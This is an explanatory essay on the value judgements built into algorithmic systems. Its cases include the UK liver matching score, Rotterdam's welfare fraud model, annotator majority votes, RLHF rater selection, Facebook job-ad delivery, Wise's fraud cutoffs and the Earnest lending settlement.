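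A score based on benefit sounds as if it should favour the young, who have more years to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why it does the opposite. Suppose a woman of 30 would live for 3.5 of the next five years on average without a transplant, and for 4.5 of them with one. A man of 60 would live for 2 of the five years without a transplant and also for 4.5 with one. Her score is 1 and his is 2.5, so he gets the liver. If the transplant would eventually give her 30 more years and him 12, a score that counted whole lifetimes would put her first. (These figures are only an illustration.)

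About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly every group lives for an average of about 4.5 of those years. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without a new liver. The previous system measured roughly the same thing. The main argument for replacing it was that the new score would also account for survival after the operation.

The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned them that the limit would understate what younger people stood to gain. In 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who learned of the score by accident and found she couldn't appeal against it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however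 ill they were. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions are unavoidable and that the system saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the one it replaced, but suspect that better estimates of need, or the move from regional to national lists, explain the improvement. Death rates on the waiting list also became more equal across ages. The yearly figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the figure has been between 6% and 12%, depending on the year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

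The five-year score is defensible if livers should go to the patients closest to death, but not if each liver should add as many years of life as possible, or if a 30-year-old has a stronger claim because she has had less of her life. The scheme's managers have made similar judgements elsewhere in the formula. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, they set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, even though the factor was statistically significant in the data.

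A formal review has since recommended changes. In its response, *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, welcomes the draft's proposal to stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also supports including quality of life, letting patients appeal, and giving them a tool to calculate their own scores. Earlier in 2025, PSC Support and other charities had asked for peer review of the algorithm's calculations in a joint submission, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). Changing how the formula treats age would probably help younger patients, but a score that still ended at five years would leave out most of what they have to gain. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still working out in November 2025 what effect the recommendations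 would have.

### When "the best label available" is a good defence

Every label is imperfect, as designers often point out when answering such criticism. They add that theirs is the best one available, a factual claim that in many cases nobody has tested. The makers of cost-prediction tools, for example, had other labels in the same claims data for years before Obermeyer and colleagues compared them.

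A label is easy to defend when it is what the organisation wants to know. An insurer that needs to set money aside for next year's claims should predict costs, and a sheriff who needs to plan jail places should predict arrests. Neither label is a proxy in these cases, but it becomes one when somebody uses the same score to decide which patient gets a nurse or which defendant is released.

A proxy can also be good enough if its errors fall evenly. If every patient's spending were 20% lower than their illness warranted, the order of patients would stay the same, and a programme for the top 3% would select the same people. If the errors are random, the model will be less accurate but won't systematically favour one group. Medical costs were a biased proxy because spending fell further short of need for Black patients. A provider can't know whether its proxy's errors fall evenly without comparing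 the label with another measure of the same construct, preferably one from a different institution.

How good a label must be depends on how the prediction will affect people. Besides its screening tool, Allegheny County has a predictive system called Hello Baby, which it uses to offer services to families early on. If Hello Baby picks out a family by mistake, the family presumably gets an offer of help it doesn't need. A mistaken result from the screening tool may bring an investigator instead. The same flawed label could therefore be acceptable for offering services but not for screening families for investigation. Even the best available label may not be good enough to justify using a score at all, because "best available" is only a comparison with other labels.

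Critics should also compare a model with what would replace it. A judge without COMPAS would still read the defendant's arrest record, and a doctor without a cost score might overlook the same patients, so dropping the model doesn't get rid of the proxy. This defence is strongest for the liver score, since somebody has to rank the patients and no ranking is neutral. But it applied when the developers had only five years of follow-up. Enough time has now passed to measure survival over a decade or more for many of the patients in their data. When designers choose a label because longer follow-up isn't available, they should set a date for someone to check whether it has become available.

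## Choosing whose data and whose judgement count

Once an organisation has decided what to predict, it needs past cases for the model to learn from. Somebody chooses which records go into the training set and how much each group should count. Somebody else, often years earlier, chose which facts the records would hold by designing the forms. When the label is an opinion, such as whether a comment is hateful, somebody also hires the people who give it and decides what to do when they disagree.

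### Proportional and balanced samples

Suppose a bank is training a phone system to recognise what callers say, and nine in ten callers are native speakers of the language. The model is small, and training comes down to a choice between two settings. Setting A mishears 10% of native speakers and 40% of non-native speakers. Setting B mishears 15% and 20%. Training picks whichever setting makes fewer mistakes on the sample. (All the figures are invented.)

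| | Errors with setting A | Errors with setting B | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sample (900 native, 100 non-native) | 90 + 40 = 130 | 135 + 20 = 155 | A |
| Balanced sample (500 native, 500 non-native) | 50 + 200 = 250 | 75 + 100 = 175 | B |
| 10,000 real callers (9,000 native, 1,000 non-native) | 900 + 400 = 1,300 | 1,350 + 200 = 1,550 | |

The algorithm and its objective are the same for both samples. With the balanced sample, the bank mishears 200 fewer non-native callers but 450 more native ones. Using the proportional sample gives every error equal weight, which produces the fewest errors overall, but a small group loses out whenever its interests conflict with those of a large one. In the balanced sample, each non-native caller counts as much as nine native callers. Training switches from A to B once non-native speakers make up more than 20% of the sample, the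 point at which each counts as much as 2.25 native speakers. Engineers can get the same effect by keeping the proportional sample and giving non-native speakers' records extra weight.

Equal and proportional samples are both defensible, but choosing either involves a value judgement. A sample with equal numbers of native and non-native speakers might still be three-quarters male, so the bank must first decide which groups to balance. A proportional sample must match some population, and the obvious one, current callers, can change because of the model. Baumann describes how non-native speakers may stop using a speech product that often gets their words wrong. The developers then receive recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for everyone else.

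Samples can also differ from the population in how often the outcome occurs. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 77,603 Arabic YouTube comments to study sexism. Because a random sample would have contained few sexist comments, they used a language model to flag likely ones and sampled those at a higher rate. The flagged comments made up 41.9% of the sample and 16.8% of the collection. This is a sensible way to spend an annotation budget, but anyone who treated the sample as representative of YouTube comments would greatly overestimate how common sexism is.

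### Learning from past decisions

A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects courts, which can observe reoffending before trial only among the defendants they release.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It approves 800 people in group A and 300 in group B, and 95% of the approved borrowers in each group repay. Judged by these repayment rates, the lender appears to treat the groups alike. But if 100 of the 200 people refused in group A and 560 of the 700 refused in group B would have repaid, it wrongly refused 12% of the good payers in group A and 66% of those in group B. The lender knows that its approval rates are 80% and 30%, but it cannot tell from its records whether the difference reflects risk.

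Tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants therefore misstate both accuracy and fairness for all applicants, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Retraining doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a decision-maker accepts only one type of person, and all of them turn out well. Each round of retraining on those cases pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, regardless of how the rejected people would have turned out.

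The lender could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that these predictions will sometimes be wrong and can amplify existing biases. The lender could instead approve some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. That would produce real evidence, but some would default, which would cost the lender money and could leave those borrowers worse off. Someone would have to decide how many defaults to accept in exchange for the information.

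Fraud investigators have the opposite problem, because they learn the truth mainly about people they already suspected.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, contacted dozens of cities about such systems, and only Rotterdam handed over its code and model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but accidentally included them in a file of charts.

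The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, and used 315 pieces of information. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. In some investigations officials only checked documents, while in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. About half of them had broken the rules, compared with around 21% of recipients the city checked at random. If the excess of rule-breakers had been the only distortion, it would have done little harm, because it would have raised everyone's score without changing the ranking. A score of 0.5 would have corresponded to a risk of about 21%.

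How people were selected for the data was a more serious problem. Rotterdam combined random checks, anonymous tips and themed checks, such as checks of all the men in one postcode. Suppose investigators find violations in 60% of the people neighbours report and 20% of those picked at random. If most of the women in the data came from tips and most of the men from random checks, the model would learn that women are much more likely to break the rules, even if they aren't. The city declined to explain in detail how it had selected people, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

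Rotterdam's set included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have included about 880. Age nevertheless influenced the score more than anything else, and being young raised it.

The recorded categories also misrepresented people's lives. Fifty-four of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' judgements. The model treated a general comment as 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if the field was blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect. About half the people had a 0 in the field for their language, and the city could not say what that meant. The label combined honest mistakes with deliberate fraud. Rotterdam itself said that many violations came from a reporting rule that recipients often didn't understand, so the model may have partly predicted who struggles with forms.

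Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing particular facts about everyone in the data and comparing the new scores. People were 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth of scores if the records described their Dutch as poor rather than good, and 1.25 times as likely if they were women rather than men. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach the top tenth as one of a single Dutch man.

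These tests show how the model treated people, but not how often it was wrong about them. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the reporters couldn't check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. A model that predicts risk will normally give some groups higher scores than others.

In Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means violations found per investigation, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210. That would be better than the "essentially random guessing" one expert saw in the evaluation, but investigators would still find no violation by about 685 of the people they investigated.

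The city could instead have trained the model only on people it had checked at random, which would have avoided the distortion from tips and themed checks. But it would then have had fewer cases to learn from, or would have had to investigate more people whom nobody suspected. (Amsterdam later tried reweighting the training data for a similar model.) The choice depends on how the city weighs intruding on many people against treating a few unfairly, and it apparently left no record of making it. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* that nobody could trace which choices officials had made on ethical questions about the algorithm. Rotterdam changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it that year. A later report by the audit office on the city's algorithms was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische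 risico's AI*.

### Majority vote as a cutoff

Rotterdam's investigators could look for facts, such as undeclared income, but whether a comment is hateful is partly a matter of opinion. Companies usually decide by paying several people, called annotators, to label each comment and taking a majority vote.

Suppose ten annotators read a comment about a religious minority, and the majority vote decides its label. Two of them belong to the minority, and both call the comment hateful. Of the other eight, two call it hateful and six don't. The comment is labelled "not hateful", just as it would have been if nobody had objected, and the label doesn't show that both annotators from the targeted group called it hateful.

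A majority vote is one possible cutoff for settling disagreement between annotators, and the company could have chosen another. If three votes were enough, the same comment would count as hateful. The choice of annotators can also change the label. If half of the ten belonged to the minority group, and people in each group objected at the same rates as before, a majority of about six would call the comment hateful.

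The platform then applies another cutoff to the model's score. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most annotators would object to a comment. If the platform hides comments that score above 80%, it hides those the model estimates have more than an 80% chance of a majority objecting, and that majority could be six annotators out of ten or all ten.

Researchers have long known that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (correlation −0.57). People who endorsed those beliefs more strongly were also slightly more likely to see racism in harmless posts written in African American English, a dialect common among Black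 Americans (correlation 0.09). A second experiment with 571 posts found similar patterns.

Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect, so a company that balanced its annotators by race alone might still penalise people who write in the dialect. Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs slightly better than other people's ratings, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

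Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed making the choice of annotators explicit. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment, and whoever runs it chooses a "jury" of annotators, for instance six men and six women. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. Moderators can see and defend their choice of jury, but they still make that choice themselves, and the jurors are simulations of people who never see the comment.

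In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined whether annotators really disagree or are just careless. They studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also marked the words that influenced their labels. When two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the words they marked overlapped substantially 73% of the time. This suggests that most of them read the post properly but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

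A model trained on majority labels matched the official label on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a prediction that matches the dissenter's label counts as wrong. More worryingly, the model was fairly confident in its errors on the disputed posts, averaging 71%.

One remedy is to train on soft labels, so that a comment with four votes out of ten gets 0.4 instead of 0. This preserves how many people objected, but not who they were. Soft labels made no significant difference on HateXplain's contested posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that they brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Training a separate output for each annotator, which HateXplain's researchers also tried, made the model less confident in its errors but no more accurate on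 contested posts.

Muhumuza and colleagues would rather change how the labels are collected, for instance by recruiting annotators from the communities that hateful posts target. They acknowledge that this would expose these annotators to more abuse, so they ask for proper pay, warnings and psychological support.

Even careful researchers have to decide who represents a community. For each of three Arabic dialects, Bazaid and Zubiaga required annotators to have been born in the relevant country, to live there and to hold its nationality. Each panel of two men and one woman decided by majority vote whether comments were sexist towards women, so the men could outvote the woman whenever the two of them agreed. The dataset keeps every individual vote, so anyone who objects to the majority rule can apply a different one.

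### Who rates language models' answers

Companies that build chatbots face the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, human raters pick the best of two or more answers from a language model. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' preferences, or whatever the company instructs them to prefer, can thus influence answers to millions of users.

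Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a company should follow its raters' judgements. Raters might be standing in for the designers, applying the company's preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. They might be providing evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they might have authority of their own, as a sample of the people the system affects. The answer determines how to treat disagreement. A company that wants stand-ins can reasonably drop raters who disagree with it, but dropping them would ruin a survey of public opinion.

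OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that it was "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When choosing raters, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic wrote of "helpful" and "harmless" in the same year that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Coyne points out that Anthropic still discussed hard cases with its raters in a chat channel, which would have mixed its own views with theirs. He worries that a company could blame independent raters for a model's behaviour while in practice controlling what they said.

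Some companies now use fewer human ratings. In constitutional AI, a method associated with Anthropic, a language model compares answers by applying written principles. The people who write the principles make many of the value judgements that raters used to make.

Raters don't always have a settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Whoever decides how much inconsistency to tolerate is therefore setting another cutoff, which can change what counts as harmful. Consistent annotators aren't necessarily the ones to trust. As the paper notes, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the company meant something else.

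The choice of raters doesn't always matter much. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people what someone should do in various situations, with ten people judging each one. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured actions that showed a given trait about equally often. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs can matter where race doesn't, so similar averages across these groups don't rule out other divisions. Still, the similar averages suggest a company should check where its raters differ before spending heavily on a demographically balanced panel.

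Outsiders can seldom do that check. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that it works with data companies whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The company promises fair pay and safe workplaces, under standards set out in its contracts. The website ConductAtlas notes that the card doesn't disclose those standards. The passage also omits the number of workers, where they live, what instructions they follow and what happens when they disagree. The Claude 4 system card was similarly brief, listing "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources of data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

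There may be good reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting workers or preventing competitors from copying a method. Those reasons apply less to the instructions for contested subjects or to a summary of the raters' countries and ages. Raters' working conditions could also matter to users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that conditions many raters share could push their answers in the same direction. If so, hiring more raters would help less than it appears to.

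### What more representative data can fix

Developers often respond to complaints about bias by promising more representative data, and sometimes that is the right answer. With 880 young people in its data instead of 52, Rotterdam could have estimated their risk far better. More recordings of non-native speakers and a larger model might let the bank's phone system recognise both groups' speech well, which would mostly remove the conflict between the two samples.

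Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, make a related case for keeping every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones. Removing a variable such as race can hide a disparity without ending it, because other variables may act as proxies. This is a good reason to record sensitive facts so that auditors can test for discrimination, but a less convincing reason to put everything into the model. Rotterdam used 315 variables, and some made matters worse. However, Danesi and colleagues assume that the data represent reality as completely as possible, and Rotterdam's did not.

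Even complete data would describe a world shaped by past decisions. A city that had investigated every welfare recipient would know exactly who had broken the reporting rules, but it would still have to decide whether to class a confused claimant with a fraudster. If a platform asked every adult in the country about the comment in the earlier example, and 40% called it hateful, the platform would still have to decide whether 40% was enough.

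Asking for a "representative" panel also involves an unstated choice. Coyne distinguishes a representative panel, which matches the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people. If the religious minority makes up a tenth of the country, a representative panel of ten has one member from it, and the other nine can always outvote her. That may be acceptable if the platform wants to know what the public thinks, but if it wants to know which comments harm the minority, it needs to include more of the minority's members and justify giving them more votes than their share of the population would.

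## Business objectives as value judgements

Companies build models to sell more loans, lose less money to fraud or keep their customers. Their staff make value judgements when they turn such a goal into something a computer can maximise and a manager can check. Some of these judgements affect people who never deal with the company.

### From a goal to a launch rule

The directors of an imaginary online lender want to "grow responsibly". Its data scientists turn this into the training objective of predicting as accurately as possible who will miss payments within a year. Managers choose the share of applicants who get a loan as their metric, the figure they watch to see how the product is doing. They also set a launch rule, under which a new model can replace the old one only if it raises approvals in a two-month trial without increasing the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

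During the trial, 800 people apply from cities and 200 from the countryside. The old model would have approved 60% of each group. The new one approves 540 city applicants and 90 rural ones. The overall approval rate rises from 60% to 63%, while the rural rate falls to 45%. If first payments hold up, the lender launches the model. The lender doesn't measure the rural approval rate separately, so the fall can't stop the launch, even though nobody decided that rural applicants mattered less.

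Sometimes the goal itself is objectionable. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities predict how small a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can gain an extra $240,000 over four years by splitting a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four $5,000 discounts for richer students, who pay the rest of their fees. Better predictions would make this scheme more profitable without helping the poor student.

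### How "lead quality" became a credit score above 500

More often the goal is vague, and staff work out what it means as they go. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at an American company they call DataVector. Its subsidiary "CarCorp" collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

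The staff first agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval processes, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists concluded that they had too little data for matching.

The team turned to credit scores instead. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, so it hoped to predict them for the rest. Market analysis and business folklore suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the task became predicting whether a person scored above that number. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, because the score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for quality.

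The cutoff of 500 was also convenient because CarCorp's suppliers used overlapping ranges, and with only two categories the data scientist no longer had to reconcile most of them. But many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which straddled the cutoff, and the models were only slightly better than a coin flip at telling who was above it. Free tax data didn't help, and the team didn't want to pay for better data without knowing whether it would help. CarCorp halted the project two months later.

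The two versions of the task would have treated people differently. With matching, someone with a score of 480 would probably have reached the dealer most willing to lend to them. With the cutoff, CarCorp might never have passed on their details, even if some dealers had lent to such people before. Matching isn't clearly fairer, because it would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while a score might have led dealers to consider people they usually overlooked. The staff discussed data, cost and accuracy but didn't debate these ethical consequences, which changed as a side effect.

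CarCorp never used the model, so nobody was denied a loan because of it. This is one project at one company, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in several of DataVector's other projects. If CarCorp had launched the model, an auditor would have found that it predicted scores above 500, but would have found no trace of the matching plan it replaced.

### Who sees a job advert

In online advertising, the advertiser and the platform each have an objective, and neither need match what the advertiser intends. An employer may want to reach men and women equally. It tells the platform to get as many clicks as possible for its budget, and the platform then decides who sees the advert. On Facebook, adverts compete in an auction each time there is space to show one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the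 formula that determines the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's software usually sets the bid within the advertiser's budget, and always estimates the other two terms.

An invented example, which ignores the quality score, shows how this can exclude women. An employer bids 50 cents per click on a job advert that 1% of men and 1.2% of women click. Showing the advert is therefore worth 0.5 cents for a man and 0.6 cents for a woman. If shops will pay 0.4 cents to reach the man and 0.8 cents to reach the woman, the employer wins the auction for the man and loses the one for the woman. Women then see fewer job adverts, even though they are more likely to click on them.

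*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) found a pattern like this with a Facebook advert for careers in science and engineering, which ran in 191 countries and was set to reach all adults. Facebook showed it to men about 2.5 million times and to women about 2 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often. Yet women clicked on the advert 0.167% of the times they saw it, on average, and men 0.131%. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, and the gap in how many men and women saw the advert had no clear connection with women's education or employment in each country.

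Price is a more likely explanation. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about five cents more for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. Women may have been priced higher because they were more likely to buy. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket. Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't observe the auctions, so they call this evidence suggestive. They also found that Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter showed similar adverts to more men than women, although on Instagram men were also more likely to click. They argue that publishing the algorithm would not have helped much, because readers would only have learned that it was designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

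An advertiser's budget can also affect who sees an advert. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same Facebook advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach proportionally fewer women without knowing it.

In another experiment, they kept the budget, target audience and timing the same and varied the job, advertising 11 kinds of work with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report users' race, so they chose the audience from North Carolina's voter records so that a user's region indicated their race. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience reached was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. All the adverts faced the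 same competition, so higher prices for some groups couldn't explain why the audiences differed between jobs. The most likely cause was Facebook's predictions of who would be interested.

Facebook seems to have made some of those predictions before anyone reacted to an advert. Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a blank square while software could still read the image. Among all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for adverts with a hidden masculine picture and about 45% for those with a hidden feminine picture.

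Ali and colleagues experimented only with their own adverts, and they don't consider every skewed audience wrong. Few people would object, for example, if mostly men saw an advert for bodybuilding. But when a platform maximises clicks on job and housing adverts, it also decides who hears about those opportunities.

### Who pays for a balanced audience

After settling a US government case over housing adverts, Meta began adjusting bids to make the audiences for some adverts more balanced by race and sex. Imana and colleagues tested the adjustment with 36 pairs of identical adverts, labelling one advert in each pair as housing to switch the adjustment on. The adjusted adverts generally had more balanced audiences, but they reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. One advert, for a hair product, would normally have gone disproportionately to Black people and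 women. In four of six comparisons, the adjustment meant that fewer people in each of the two groups compared saw it.

Meta applies the same system voluntarily to job and credit adverts, apparently with less effect. Black people made up 60% to 65% of the hair product's audience without the adjustment, 55% to 60% with a job or credit label, and 43% to 44% with the housing label. This part of the audit used only one product, but it suggests that Meta balanced audiences less strictly where no settlement required it.

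An advertiser can also run a separate campaign for each group and decide how much to spend on each. In tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. But it isn't always possible. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate versions of their careers advert for men and women, Facebook rejected the adverts because its rules against employment discrimination don't allow job adverts that exclude either sex. A rule that prevents employers from deliberately excluding women therefore also stopped an advertiser from correcting the platform's imbalance.

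*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted half its audience to be women, but Google kept showing the adverts to more men. Separate campaigns for men and women would have missed everyone whose sex Google couldn't infer, a group that probably includes more poor and non-binary people. The researchers therefore gave these "unknown" users a share of the budget. This was cheaper than targeting only men and women, and it produced a more balanced audience than ignoring sex altogether. The agency still had to decide how many fewer people it was willing to reach in exchange for a better balance.

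European equality bodies have started to hold the platform responsible. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the campaign group Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies from the jobs site Indeed on Facebook, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. It held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, Dotto (2025) reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

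The Dutch institute reasoned that showing job adverts is a service and that service providers must not discriminate, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. By this reasoning, an employer's good intentions don't excuse the platform. France's Defender of Rights also found indirect sex discrimination that October, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

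### Tuning fraud checks to business goals

The lending formula described earlier converts a lender's profits and losses into a cutoff. A fraud team must also set cutoffs, but with more goals to balance. The money-transfer company Wise describes its approach in *Human-in-the-Loop Threshold Management System for Machine Learning Models*. It divides customers into groups, for example by region or by whether they are individuals or businesses, and gives each group its own cutoff. In the company's illustration, one group has a cutoff of 0.7 and another 0.55, so a transfer that scores 0.6 would go through for a customer in the first group but not in the second.

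Staff without technical training enter the limits that the cutoffs must meet. Some limits come from regulators, such as a maximum false positive rate in a particular country. Others come from the business, such as the number of transfers Wise can hold for checking each day. Staff then choose what to maximise for each group, and the software searches for the best combination of cutoffs. Staff can compare several options and deploy one with a single click.

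This is better than leaving the cutoffs to a programmer's habits, because the people who choose understand the business and the system records each run's limits, goals and resulting cutoffs. Rotterdam had no such record of the choices behind its welfare fraud model.

But the goals on offer can hide judgements of their own. One option is the F2 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught and gives more weight to the latter. Where TP is the number of frauds caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of legitimate transfers flagged,

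F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

When a manager chooses F2 as the goal, how much worse a missed fraud counts than a false alarm depends on the model, although the ratio might appear to be fixed at four to one. If scores are calibrated and no other limits apply, F2 is highest when the cutoff is a fifth of the best F2 the model can achieve. If the model achieves 0.8 for one group of customers, the cutoff is 0.16, and a missed fraud counts as about five times as bad as a false alarm. If it achieves only 0.5 for another group, the cutoff is 0.10 and the ratio is nine. Customers in the group whose fraud is harder to predict are therefore flagged at lower scores, even though the manager chose the same goal for both groups.

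Wise considers the harm to legitimate customers, since delays damage their trust. It also lists bias and fairness among the risks the system helps to manage, but it doesn't name a measure for either. A manager comparing two options would see the effect on Wise's own customer groups, which may not match nationality, age or race.

### The variables in Earnest's lending model

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, some of which concerned the variables in its model. One of these variables was the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate associated with a particular college. A model trained to predict defaults will tend to use such a variable if it improves the predictions. But using it means that two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history can get different scores because the default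 rates associated with their colleges differ.

The state's attorney general alleged that this variable, though apparently neutral, had a disparate impact, meaning that it harmed some groups more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Black and Hispanic applicants for one of Earnest's products were more likely than white applicants to be turned down or offered worse terms. The office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested them for disparate impact.

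Earnest's three-stage process used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants before a full assessment, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). One of these rules automatically rejected people because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to stop using that rule and the Cohort Default Rate.

The case settled, so no court tested the allegations. The announcement doesn't give the size of the disparity or how much the variable improved predictions, and both would matter in judging whether Earnest had a good reason to use it. Lawyers still took the case as a warning, and *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) advised clients about it within days. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes it as the latest example of states taking action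 while the federal government does less.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Many models often perform about equally well on a task but differ in other ways, which is called model multiplicity. A lender accused of discrimination therefore may not be able to defend itself by saying it used the most accurate model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes procedural multiplicity, where models reach equally accurate predictions in different ways, from predictive multiplicity, where models are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Under predictive multiplicity, the choice of model changes who gets a loan.

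Imagine a lender testing two models on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 800 people would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused, group A | 100 | 150 |
| Good payers refused, group B | 200 | 150 |
| Defaulters approved, group A | 60 | 50 |
| Defaulters approved, group B | 40 | 50 |
| Total errors | 400 | 400 |
| Selection rate, group A | 76% | 70% |
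| Selection rate, group B | 64% | 70% |

Both models are 80% accurate. They refuse the same number of good payers and approve the same number of defaulters, so if all loans are alike, the lender earns the same from either. If a data scientist happens to build Model 1 first and stops because it passes the launch rule, they have chosen a 12-point gap in selection rates without comparing it with another model's.

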